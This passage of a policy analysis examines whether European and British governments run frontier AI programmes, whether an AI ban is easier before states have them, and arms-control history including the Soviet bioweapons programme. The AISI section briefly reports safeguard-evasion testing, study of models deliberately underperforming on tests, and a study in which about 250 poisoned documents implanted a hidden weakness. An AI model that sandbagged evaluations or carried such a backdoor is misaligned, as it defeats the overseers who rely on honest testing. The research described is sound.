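The team used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 Nvidia chips in Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano. The main run took about 6 million chip-hours, not counting failures and downtime, but CSCS (2026) says it used 4,096 chips for three months, which would be nearly 9 million chip-hours. At the $2 a chip-hour assumed for Falcon, the run would have cost between $12 million and $18 million. By the team's estimate of 560 watts a chip, the 4,096 chips drew about 2.3 megawatts, less than a hundredth of what xAI's Colossus needed. Foreign inspectors looking for unusual power use would have little chance of noticing a run of this size.

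These figures show that each chip averaged about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, roughly 32% of its theoretical speed. At that rate, the whole Alps machine would need about six months to reach 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Much of the work was engineering that no published training recipe would have covered. Slow storage and a fault in Nvidia's driver made the training speed fluctuate, and a bug in the operating system crashed parts of the machine. The supercomputing centre's engineers fixed these problems with help from industry partners, and the team published what it learned.

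The researchers also did original work on training methods. They tested a new model design and training set-up on small models, where it made training 30 to 40% more efficient. To keep the model from memorizing passages, they left some tokens out of the error calculation used to train it. They also removed data from websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, including data collected before the owners opted out.

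These limits on the data probably made Apertus less capable. Swissinfo reports that the model remains well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning, though the canton of Ticino has chosen it for translating official documents. A member of the project said the team had not designed it to rival ChatGPT.

A larger model, Apertus 2.0, is in training and due in 2027. According to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*, project co-leader Imanol Schlag said it would be the largest model that the project's own infrastructure could train. If it trained on 4,096 chips for six months at the earlier speed, it would use about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half of today's threshold. Schlag defended the project by saying that Switzerland can't count on access to foreign AI. In June, Anthropic had blocked access to Claude because of American export controls.

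Apertus clearly meets the criteria for general-purpose models and original research, but clearly does not meet the one for compute. It partly meets the criterion for government control. Public institutions employ most of the researchers, and EPFL's *Apertus* lists the supercomputing centre and the board that oversees the federal institutes as funders. But academics lead the project, and anyone can download the weights.

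### The EU's public models

BLOOM, a 2022 model, came closer to the frontier of its day. About a thousand researchers trained it on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. It had 176 billion parameters and was trained on 366 billion tokens, so training took about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a little under a sixth of the compute for Google's PaLM, released three months earlier. The training used about 1.1 million chip-hours, and France gave computing time worth around €3 million. BLOOM would have passed the compute test at the time, but it was not a state programme because a company, Hugging Face, coordinated the work.

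Later EU-backed models have been further behind. EuroLLM, from a group of universities and companies, has a 22-billion-parameter version that the group reports training on about 4 trillion tokens. That comes to 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about a hundredth of the threshold, and would take roughly half a million chip-hours at the speed of Apertus's chips.

Twenty organisations started OpenEuroLLM in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, of which the EU pays €20.6 million. At $2 per chip-hour, the whole budget would buy about 21 million chip-hours. At Apertus's speed, that would provide about half the computation needed to reach the threshold, with nothing left for salaries or experiments.

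The EU has also tried to support private developers. A 2024 competition divided €1 million and 8 million chip-hours among four start-ups. Together, they received only a third more chip-hours than Apertus's main training run used. In October 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced a Frontier AI Initiative, a plan to bring European developers together. The announcement did not create a public research team.

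Europe's private companies are closer to the frontier than its public bodies. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) estimates that European companies are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, but finds that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

### The gigafactories

The Commission's main response to the shortage of computing is to help build as many as seven "AI gigafactories", large data centres for training and running models. sofokleous10.gr's *Η Ελλάδα στις χώρες που διεκδικούν τα AI gigafactories της ΕΕ* (2026) reports that the four smaller sites would have 25,000 to 75,000 chips each and the three larger ones 40,000 to 100,000.

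The Commission originally planned €20 billion of public money for the sites. It has since halved that to €10 billion, according to e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne*, and hopes private investors will add €20 billion. The EU would pay half of the public share and national governments the other half.

The EU has so far committed only €1 billion. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*, it would pay up to €100 million for each smaller site and €200 million for each larger one in the first phase, which adds up to that €1 billion. The second phase would cost the EU up to €4 billion more, but that money depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034, which governments have not yet agreed.

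By early December 2026 the Commission had not chosen any sites. It opened the competition in July with a deadline of 12 November, then extended it after receiving no bids (Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026)). Bids for the larger sites are now due on 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*, and those for the smaller ones on 4 February 2027. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, called the delay "very regrettable" but said governments had asked for more time to arrange financing and contracts (ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026)). She hoped projects could start within a year.

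Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays a report in which three anonymous participants said that interest in bidding was giving way to scepticism. According to the report, few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models, and the public money covers chips but not buildings, electricity or staff. This account is second-hand, though the lack of early bids is consistent with it. A senior Commission official disputes it and says that demand already exceeds what existing computers can supply.

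A finished gigafactory would be powerful enough for a state frontier programme by today's standard. With 100,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's B200, running at 40% of their theoretical speed, it could complete a training run at the current threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about a week. But the first sites are unlikely to open before late 2028. If the threshold grows fivefold a year, it will be about 25 times higher by then, and a run that meets it would take the same chips more than five months.

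Private or mixed consortia would build the EU's AI gigafactories, and the EU's supercomputing body and 18 member states would buy time on them. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the tender calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". Governments would not own the sites or employ their users. The chips would still be American, at least at first. A government could use its share of the time to train a model, but it would first need to find a research team.

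### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

Some researchers want Europe to do frontier research itself, in a shared public laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle-physics centre near Geneva that 12 European states founded in 1954. A network of AI researchers called CLAIRE argued for this in 2018. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, later drew up a detailed plan and estimated that the first three years would cost €30–35 billion, at least thirty times what the EU has committed to the gigafactories.

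Supporters of a joint European AI laboratory modelled on CERN argue that no European country has enough money, chips and researchers to reach the frontier alone. A public laboratory could also put more effort into safety than a company under commercial pressure. But CERN is an imperfect model because its discoveries have little immediate commercial or military value, which lets its members publish them and share the credit. Frontier models have great commercial and military value, so the laboratory's members would have to agree on who may hold the weights and who may use the models in a war.

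Politicians have compared much smaller plans to CERN. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, did so when she announced the gigafactories in February 2025, although they would mostly rent out computing power. The Commission has also linked the idea of a CERN for AI to RAISE, a pilot programme that began in November 2025 with €107 million for AI in science. It resembles a small Genesis Mission more than a frontier laboratory.

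A laboratory as large as the one the Centre for Future Generations proposed could meet all four criteria, with several governments sharing control. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have committed money to one.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, does research on frontier models but does not train them. Its staff are government employees. In 2025 they included more than 100 technical staff, some of whom had come from leading AI companies. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) describes AISI as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the most advanced models.

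Before a company releases a model, AISI may test whether the model can break into computer systems or help someone make a biological weapon. Its staff also try to get past the model's safeguards and study whether a model might deliberately do badly on tests. To do this well, they have to give the model tools, write instructions that bring out its full ability and sometimes train it a little further.

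The institute also takes part in research that involves training small models. In 2025 its researchers worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on a study of poisoned training data, meaning documents planted to give a model a hidden weakness. The team trained models of up to 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 such documents were enough to create the weakness at every size they tried. Training the largest model took around 2 × 10²² FLOP, about 1/2,500 of the threshold.

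In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for AISI as part of a wider AI package (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). That is about $160 million, enough to rent 80 million chip-hours at $2 each. At Apertus's speed, they would support a run of about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the threshold. Britain could therefore pay for a single large run with roughly the amount it is adding to its spending on testing, not counting the cost of data, staff and experiments.

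### Testing by permission

AISI tests models under voluntary agreements with the companies, which do not guarantee it access. In September 2026 its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, which was available only to American organisations. The institute had, however, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). An American official explained the policy to Politico: "Because they're American companies" (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). A delay of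 a few months could leave AISI testing models that the public already uses.

In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, so it is unclear whether they included Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models. He told reporters that a country relying on "someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement was (The Indian Express).

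### Britain's sovereign AI programme

The government has responded to this dependence with a £1.1 billion sovereignty plan. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* reports that £750 million of it is for a national AI supercomputer and domestic chip capabilities. If all £750 million were spent on the supercomputer, it would buy nearly 29,000 chips at Colossus's prices, enough to complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about seven weeks. Britain's present machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 chips of the type used in Alps and would need about eleven months for the same run.

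Most of the programme's other support goes to companies. The October package added £60 million to a fund that invests in British AI firms and £60 million to a scheme that makes the government an early customer for their products. That scheme now has £180 million, but its first two contracts, announced on 2 December, total £5.1 million (Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026)). Under one, Arondite will make it easier for the armed forces to switch between AI models from different suppliers. Under the other, Doubleword will run open-weight models cheaply on British computers. Both contracts should make the government less dependent on any single supplier, but neither pays for training a frontier model. Companies in the scheme keep the intellectual property they create.

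Some of the new public work will increase dependence on American companies. The British government is putting £100 million into a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic are to supply up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

### What testers could contribute to a ban or a programme

An international agreement would need people with AISI's skills. Inspectors can check a limit on training compute partly by counting chips and reading logs. A limit on what models can do is harder to check, because somebody has to test the models, and a developer with something to hide might train a model to perform badly. Britain has built up this expertise without a frontier programme, so states that have given up such research or never started it could still help to check on others. But the American request shows how easily another government can interrupt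 voluntary access, so inspectors would need a legal right to test.

The skills a state uses to test AI models would also help it start building them. A set of automatically marked programming problems can serve to test a finished model or to train one through reinforcement learning. Testers who have studied models from several companies also have a good idea of which abilities are improving fastest and which methods bring them out.

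Testers learn much less about the first and most expensive stage of training, because they don't have to assemble trillions of tokens or keep thousands of chips working together for months. The Swiss team has done both, though on a smaller scale than the companies. A European government that hired from both groups would have staff experienced in most stages of the work.

### How Europe and Britain measure up

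AISI does not meet the criteria for a state frontier programme, because it does not produce general-purpose models and has trained nothing near the threshold. The government controls AISI's staff and agenda, but the companies keep the weights of the models it tests. A secret British programme is unlikely, with a chance below 5%, because a run at the threshold would occupy the country's best-known public AI computer for most of a year. The government could rent chips instead, but it would still have to recruit a training team without anyone noticing.

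The EU has no programme either. Its public models are too small, and the gigafactories are so far a plan for buying computing power.

A ban set near the present frontier would therefore not stop any known public research in Europe, and Apertus 2.0 could probably go ahead. The ban could still disrupt the gigafactory plan, because European companies would have less reason to rent such large machines for training. If it covered only private companies, governments that had already paid for the chips might use the spare capacity to train a model of their own.

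## Whether a ban is easier before states have programmes

No public evidence shows that any of the governments examined so far runs a state frontier programme. A supporter of a prohibition could take this as a reason to act soon, since states may find it easier to renounce research they have never done. The argument rests on four claims:

1. No agency has a programme to defend. A ministry with its own frontier laboratory would have staff, contractors and friendly politicians who would resist a ban.
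2. Governments have sunk little money into such research, so they would have little to write off.
3. No state programme has a lead that its government would want a treaty to preserve.
4. Inspectors would see fewer military secrets, because they would visit companies' data centres and not weapons laboratories.

### Who makes the argument

Apparently nobody has published the whole argument as it applies to frontier AI research, so this version is a reconstruction. The closest source, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), is about military AI. It says that states can find it easier to ban a new weapon because their forces do not yet depend on it and it may have no "internal bureaucratic advocates". It adds that novelty can also make a ban harder, because armed forces are reluctant to give up something before they know how useful it is. *What 80 Years of Arms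 Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) urges states to limit autonomous weapons before armies build their doctrine around them.

Campaigners against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, want an early ban for other reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue on the website of their 2025 book that a ban now need not be very intrusive, because frontier training still takes enormous numbers of chips. They add that further research might one day make such training possible on a laptop (If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*). Their ban would bind governments as well as companies, but they expect states to accept it out of fear of extinction, whether or not those states have programmes.

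*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that secret data centres would become much less likely if the major powers immediately began tracking all AI chips. By contrast, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States and China have already merged their companies into national projects before they agree to slow down. So some people who work on such agreements do not assume that states will still lack programmes when they agree.

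### How well the claims fit the present

The claim about money is mostly true for now. The EU's gigafactories and South Korea's frontier project are still only plans. Both governments could have much more at stake within two or three years.

Advocates inside government are already appearing. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Cook and Pruet, 2025) argues that the present American defence programme cannot by itself protect the country against threats from AI. Cook and Pruet both have ties to Los Alamos National Laboratory, and they propose changes to the laboratories that maintain the country's nuclear weapons. People like them could argue for starting a frontier programme, though Cook and Pruet are not defending an existing one.

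The claim about leads is the weakest, because countries can have a lead through their companies. American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones, so Washington could see a ban as giving up an advantage, and Beijing could see it as making its disadvantage permanent. The fear of being overtaken also does not depend on who owns the laboratories. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a race whose participants say they would like to slow down but fear that others would overtake them.

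### Four preventive bans

States have agreed to a few preventive bans, which forbid a weapon or activity before states have deployed it. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. They had research stations on the continent, often with military staff, and seven of them claimed territory there. They agreed not to build military bases, test weapons or explode nuclear devices in Antarctica, but the seven did not have to give up their claims. The treaty lets its main parties inspect any station at any time, and it has held for more than 60 years.

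The superpowers had more of the relevant technology when they accepted the Outer Space Treaty in 1967. Both had exploded nuclear weapons in space during tests, and both had rockets that could put one into orbit. They agreed not to station nuclear weapons there but kept their ground-based missiles. The Soviet Union later deployed a missile designed to travel part of an orbit, and the United States accepted that this did not break the treaty. There is no public evidence that any state has put a nuclear weapon in orbit. In 2024, however, American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which Russia denied.

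The Seabed Treaty of 1971 required even less of states. It forbids them to place nuclear weapons on the ocean floor more than 12 miles from the coast, where no state had placed any. The superpowers kept their missile submarines, which could move and were harder to find than a fixed launcher. The treaty has held, but it is weak evidence that states will give up something they want. Scharre and Lamberth find that bans on taking weapons into new places, such as Antarctica and the Moon, worked only where the limit was clear and the military value was low.

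Blinding lasers are a better test, because some states were developing them. A Chinese company was advertising one for sale in 1995, and the Pentagon cancelled its own programme shortly before states agreed to a protocol that bans lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies could keep lasers that dazzle people temporarily or guide weapons. Scharre and Lamberth judge that the ban has worked remarkably well so far.

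The laser ban suggests that an early ban is not always easier to agree. States had rejected previous proposals because they considered the weapons "science fiction", according to an article published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019). They agreed only once the weapons were close to the battlefield. For AI, the best moment may likewise come after governments have seen a serious danger, and by then some may have started programmes.

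An early ban can also collapse when the technology improves. In 1899 states agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. No army had a useful bomber, so states gave up almost nothing. By 1907 aircraft were improving, and France, Germany and Italy refused to renew the ban. In 1911 Italian airmen bombed targets in Libya.

Autonomous weapons may be following the same pattern. Diplomats began discussing them at the UN in 2014, when few armies had them. More than a decade later, states were still deciding whether to negotiate a treaty, and such weapons were causing daily casualties in Ukraine (Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*).

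### When states already had the bomb

Nuclear weapons show what can happen when negotiations start late. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN for an international authority that would control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, from uranium mines to reactors. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy them first, and refused to give up its own Security Council veto over punishments for cheating. The plan never took effect. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

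The failure of the Baruch Plan fits the argument, though a single case cannot settle it. The United States had a lead to protect, and the Soviet Union had a programme it wanted to finish. But the two governments also deeply distrusted each other, and Stalin did not want foreign inspectors roaming the country. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that rivals with opposing aims cannot reach meaningful agreements, because one side wants to preserve the existing order and the other wants to upset it. If he is right, a ban would probably have failed even before the Manhattan Project.

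The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 exempted existing nuclear weapons programmes. It allowed the five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep nuclear weapons. In return, these states promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections of their civilian nuclear sites.

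This exemption suited the two strongest states. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their dominance. If the United States and China had national AI projects by 2030, they might also prefer a treaty that stopped everyone else. A ban signed before then could apply the same rule to all states, although the two countries would still have the strongest companies.

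The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's record is fairly good. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. Of those nine, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Some governments gave up programmes they had already started. Sweden abandoned its weapons research, and South Africa dismantled six bombs before it joined the treaty in 1991. So states can be persuaded to end a programme, but the most powerful ones have kept theirs.

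### Why inspections are hard to accept

A theory in political science supports the argument's claim about inspectors. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) note that an arms race is expensive, so both sides would often be better off with a limit. A state could show that it was complying by letting inspectors in, so fear of cheating does not fully explain why such agreements are rare. But the inspectors may also learn things that would help their own side win a war.

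Coe and Vaynman set this out in a model with two states, one that could arm and one that monitors it. If we leave out their discount for future gains, cheating does not pay when

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret project succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects it. S is the total benefit of keeping the agreement, which is the most the monitoring state could offer as a reward. G is how much more the cheater would gain from success than from being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the project. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose because the project succeeds and becomes known or because the other state discovers it first.

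Suppose, in arbitrary units, that S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. If a secret project has a 20% chance of success, the monitoring state needs at least a 37.5% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success rises to 30% and nothing else changes, the required chance of detection rises to about 71%. A state that can take over a company with trained staff and working computers may succeed quickly, so other states would want to monitor it closely.

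Monitoring also has an upper limit. If inspectors learn too much, their government may do better by attacking or joining an arms race than by keeping the agreement, so the inspected state will refuse to let them in. An agreement is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating stays below this limit.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on several cases. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily see under construction. They did not agree to limit air and land forces, partly because Britain feared that inspections would reveal how weak its defences were. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspections even after it had stopped its weapons programmes. Inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and security service, and he feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him.

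When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, they found a way to check compliance without revealing the design of other missiles. American negotiators first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, but their own government realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final proposal limited access to one missile factory, where a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type.

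### Whether private data centres ease the problem

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky at sites that belong to civilian firms with no role in security. They do not discuss AI, but many AI data centres come close to that description. A foreign inspector at a commercial data centre would probably learn less about the American military than one at a nuclear weapons laboratory such as Livermore. This is a good reason to agree on inspections before frontier research moves to government laboratories.

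The advantage of an early ban is already shrinking. The big American cloud companies also serve the Pentagon, so the US government may not want foreign inspectors in some of their buildings. It could exclude those sites from inspection, but it could then hide a training run there. Model weights and training methods are also valuable secrets, whoever owns them. In China, private ownership is little guide to whether the state has an interest in a site.

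Private ownership can even make cheating on a ban easier. Many aircraft factories between the world wars were privately owned, and governments could quickly switch them from making airliners to making bombers. A data centre that runs AI models for customers could likewise start training a new model, and it might look almost the same from outside.

One way to avoid this problem is to ban the civilian activity as well. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, making violations easier to spot but at great cost to the civilian economy. A ban on all large training runs would similarly spare inspectors from deciding whether a run was civilian or military, though they would still have to tell training from ordinary use. Companies and their customers would bear most of the cost.

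Inspectors at known sites would still miss secret ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, acknowledges that secret sites could undermine the agreement. The political conditions for any kind of inspection are also poor. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026 without a successor.

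### Objections to the argument

AI companies could resist a ban as effectively as any government agency. They have spent far more on frontier research than governments have, and better models are their main product. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* calls the leading laboratories "powerful actors" that can change global security faster than states can write rules.

Companies have sometimes accepted a ban, though. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention in the 1990s, but that treaty did not restrict most of its business. A limit on training would cost AI companies more, although it would also restrain the rivals they fear. In July 2026, some of their employees asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). They wanted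 the option of slowing down, not a ban, and they do not speak for their employers.

Governments also depend on the companies' models, so they could oppose a ban even without a programme of their own. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* predicts that governments will be important customers of AI firms even if they never take over the research. But a ban would let armies keep the models they already have, and if everyone complied, their rivals would lose future improvements too. A ban like this is easier to accept than disarmament, though defence ministries would probably still ask for exemptions.

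A harder objection to answer is that preventive bans succeed mainly when the weapon has little value. Governments think frontier AI could be extremely valuable to their armed forces and economies. A sceptical article from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) argues that arms control was never designed for a general-purpose technology in which states compete over chips, talent and energy. Chemical weapons are a partial counterexample, because most states have refrained from using them in war despite their military value. Fear of retaliation helped, but a state that trained a model in secret might not expect any. The Soviet Union secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention soon after signing it in 1972.

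Yudkowsky and Soares reply that superintelligence has no military value because it would kill everyone, including the people who built it. A government that believed this would have no reason to cheat on a ban. They concede in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* (If Anyone Builds It) that a reckless state might go ahead if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They think those odds are badly wrong, but a government without a programme would have a strong motive to start one if it accepted them.

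## The Soviet biological weapons programme after the 1972 ban

The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972 and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. This is the main historical evidence for the fear that states would respond to an AI ban by secretly doing the forbidden research themselves. The evidence is imperfect because the Soviet Union had been working on such weapons for more than 40 years before it signed.

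Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's 2012 history, for which they interviewed about a dozen of the programme's former scientists. Most had worked on the civilian side and were not cleared to know why the leadership had ordered the work. The Russian defence ministry's archives are still closed, so the programme's size is better established than the leadership's reasons for it.

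### A treaty without inspectors

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. The government destroyed its stocks over the next few years and converted the laboratories. Britain, which had already given up its programme, proposed a treaty. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the two governments removed a ban on research and the provisions for on-site inspection from the British draft.

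States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax bacteria to make a vaccine but not to make a weapon. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

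### Biopreparat

The Soviet leadership decided to expand its programme before it signed the 1972 treaty. Leitenberg dates the decision to the end of 1971, while Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016) places it between 1969 and 1971. Either way, the leaders probably never intended to comply. In June 1975 the Soviet representative told a UN disarmament conference that his country had ratified the treaty and had nothing to destroy because it had never had an offensive programme.

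In April 1974 the government set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for medicines and vaccines. A directorate of the defence ministry gave it secret orders. Biopreparat's scientists used genetic engineering, then a new technique, to make bacteria that resisted antibiotics or that standard medical tests would miss. The defence ministry kept its own laboratories, and the agriculture and health ministries also took part.

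Estimates of the programme's size at its height in the 1980s are fairly close. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history puts the total at 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's second-in-command before he moved to the United States, gives about 70,000. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* divides his figure into about 40,000 people at Biopreparat, 15,000 at the military institutes and 10,000 working on weapons against crops and livestock. Other estimates of Biopreparat's staff start at 30,000. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, and Issues in Science and Technology counts 52.

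*The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) estimates that the Soviet programme was probably more than ten times as large as the American one had been before 1969. At least seven factories were ready to switch to making weapons, and together they could have started producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

The military results were less impressive. Leitenberg reports that the stockpiles in 1990 were still ordinary strains, not genetically modified ones, and that the delivery systems could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska.

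### The Sverdlovsk leak and the defectors

In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and drifted over a residential area. At least 68 people died, according to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012). The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials publicly said they suspected a leak, but they had no right to inspect the site, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The defence ministry closed the plant and moved production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

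Western governments learned how large the programme was only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that it was ten times as large as British or American intelligence had estimated. The Convention had by then been in force for more than 14 years.

The programme continued even after it was exposed. Leitenberg counts as many as 15 occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when American and British leaders or officials pressed the Soviet government to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. When foreign inspectors visited four sites in 1991, they found clean tanks and laboratories with their equipment removed.

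Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered its closure. That September Russia agreed to let British and American experts visit its military laboratories, but its negotiators stalled and the talks ended in 1996. Three of the laboratories have stayed closed to outsiders. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia has again denied that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme, and Leitenberg says it is unknown whether the work ever fully stopped.

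### Why the Soviet Union cheated

Many people in the programme thought the Americans were cheating too. Former scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had briefed them on secret American weapons research and told them the Soviet Union had to keep up. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial.

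The FBI and the Army had encouraged this suspicion by feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons from 1965. Even after Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to suggest that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas calling this "a horrendous mistake", and their book suggests that the deception may have led the Soviet Union to expand its work on anthrax. In later testimony to Congress, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. The Politburo documents he has seen, which date from 1986 onwards, never mention it.

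Soviet intelligence chiefs probably knew that the American programme had ended. But military intelligence routinely exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money for new weapons. The belief that the Americans were cheating therefore came partly from institutions that benefited from it.

The programme's main scientific advocate was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology was far behind the West, largely because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up, and he reportedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine. But nearly all the former scientists he interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov had done more than anyone to win political support for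 the new programme.

Ovchinnikov had a military ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme. In the late 1960s it was producing so little that commanders considered closing it, and some thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Genetic engineering let Smirnov argue for keeping and enlarging it. His case also suited generals who feared American technology and the size of China's population.

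Modern biology made the programme easy to disguise. The Soviet Union had a large industry that grew microbes for medicines and animal feed, and a genuine programme to defend against germ warfare. If a local official asked what a Biopreparat institute was doing, the staff could say it was secret defensive research. Zilinskas found that most of the people working on the weapons did not know the programme's overall purpose.

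Finally, the leaders had little reason to expect to be caught, because there were no inspections. The Soviet Union also had little to lose by giving up the agreement, because the United States had already abandoned its biological weapons without asking for anything in return. In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, a state cheats when both conditions hold.

### States that start with less

The Soviet Union already had a biological weapons programme, which made violating the ban much easier. Zilinskas lists the existing programme first among six factors behind the decision, because it gave supporters of genetic engineering an institution from which to argue. Smirnov saved the programme from closure, and a state without a programme would have no one in that position. The Soviet case is therefore better evidence of what states do with research they already have than of whether they would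 start such research after a ban.

The Soviet case is still relevant to states that start late, because much of Biopreparat was new and the Soviet Union built it in a field where its scientists were years behind. A state can also start a programme after joining the ban. South Africa ratified the Convention in 1975 and began Project Coast, a secret chemical and biological programme, in 1981. Project Coast used private front companies and was tiny compared with the Soviet programme.

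Unlike the Soviet Union, Sweden ended its weapons research after signing a treaty. Its defence research institute began studying nuclear weapons in 1945, and by the late 1950s it had the reactors and expertise to aim for a bomb. The government kept the option open for another decade by allowing research on protection against nuclear weapons, some of which was also useful for designing them. But a bomb would have taken money from the rest of the armed forces, many Social Democrats opposed it, and Sweden could expect some protection from the United States. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, wound down the remaining weapons research over the next few years and accepted international inspections. It has not sought nuclear weapons since, although it kept a nuclear power industry. The treaty mainly confirmed a choice that Sweden's leaders had largely made before they signed.

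### How a secret AI programme would compare

A frontier AI programme would be easier to find than a biological weapons programme, at least on today's hardware. A biological weapons laboratory can look like any other microbiology institute, and a seed culture of anthrax fits in a vial the size of a thumbnail. The smallest training run that would qualify a state programme as frontier would occupy a supercomputer as large as El Capitan for about a month, and a programme like OpenAI's would need about twenty times as much computing power.

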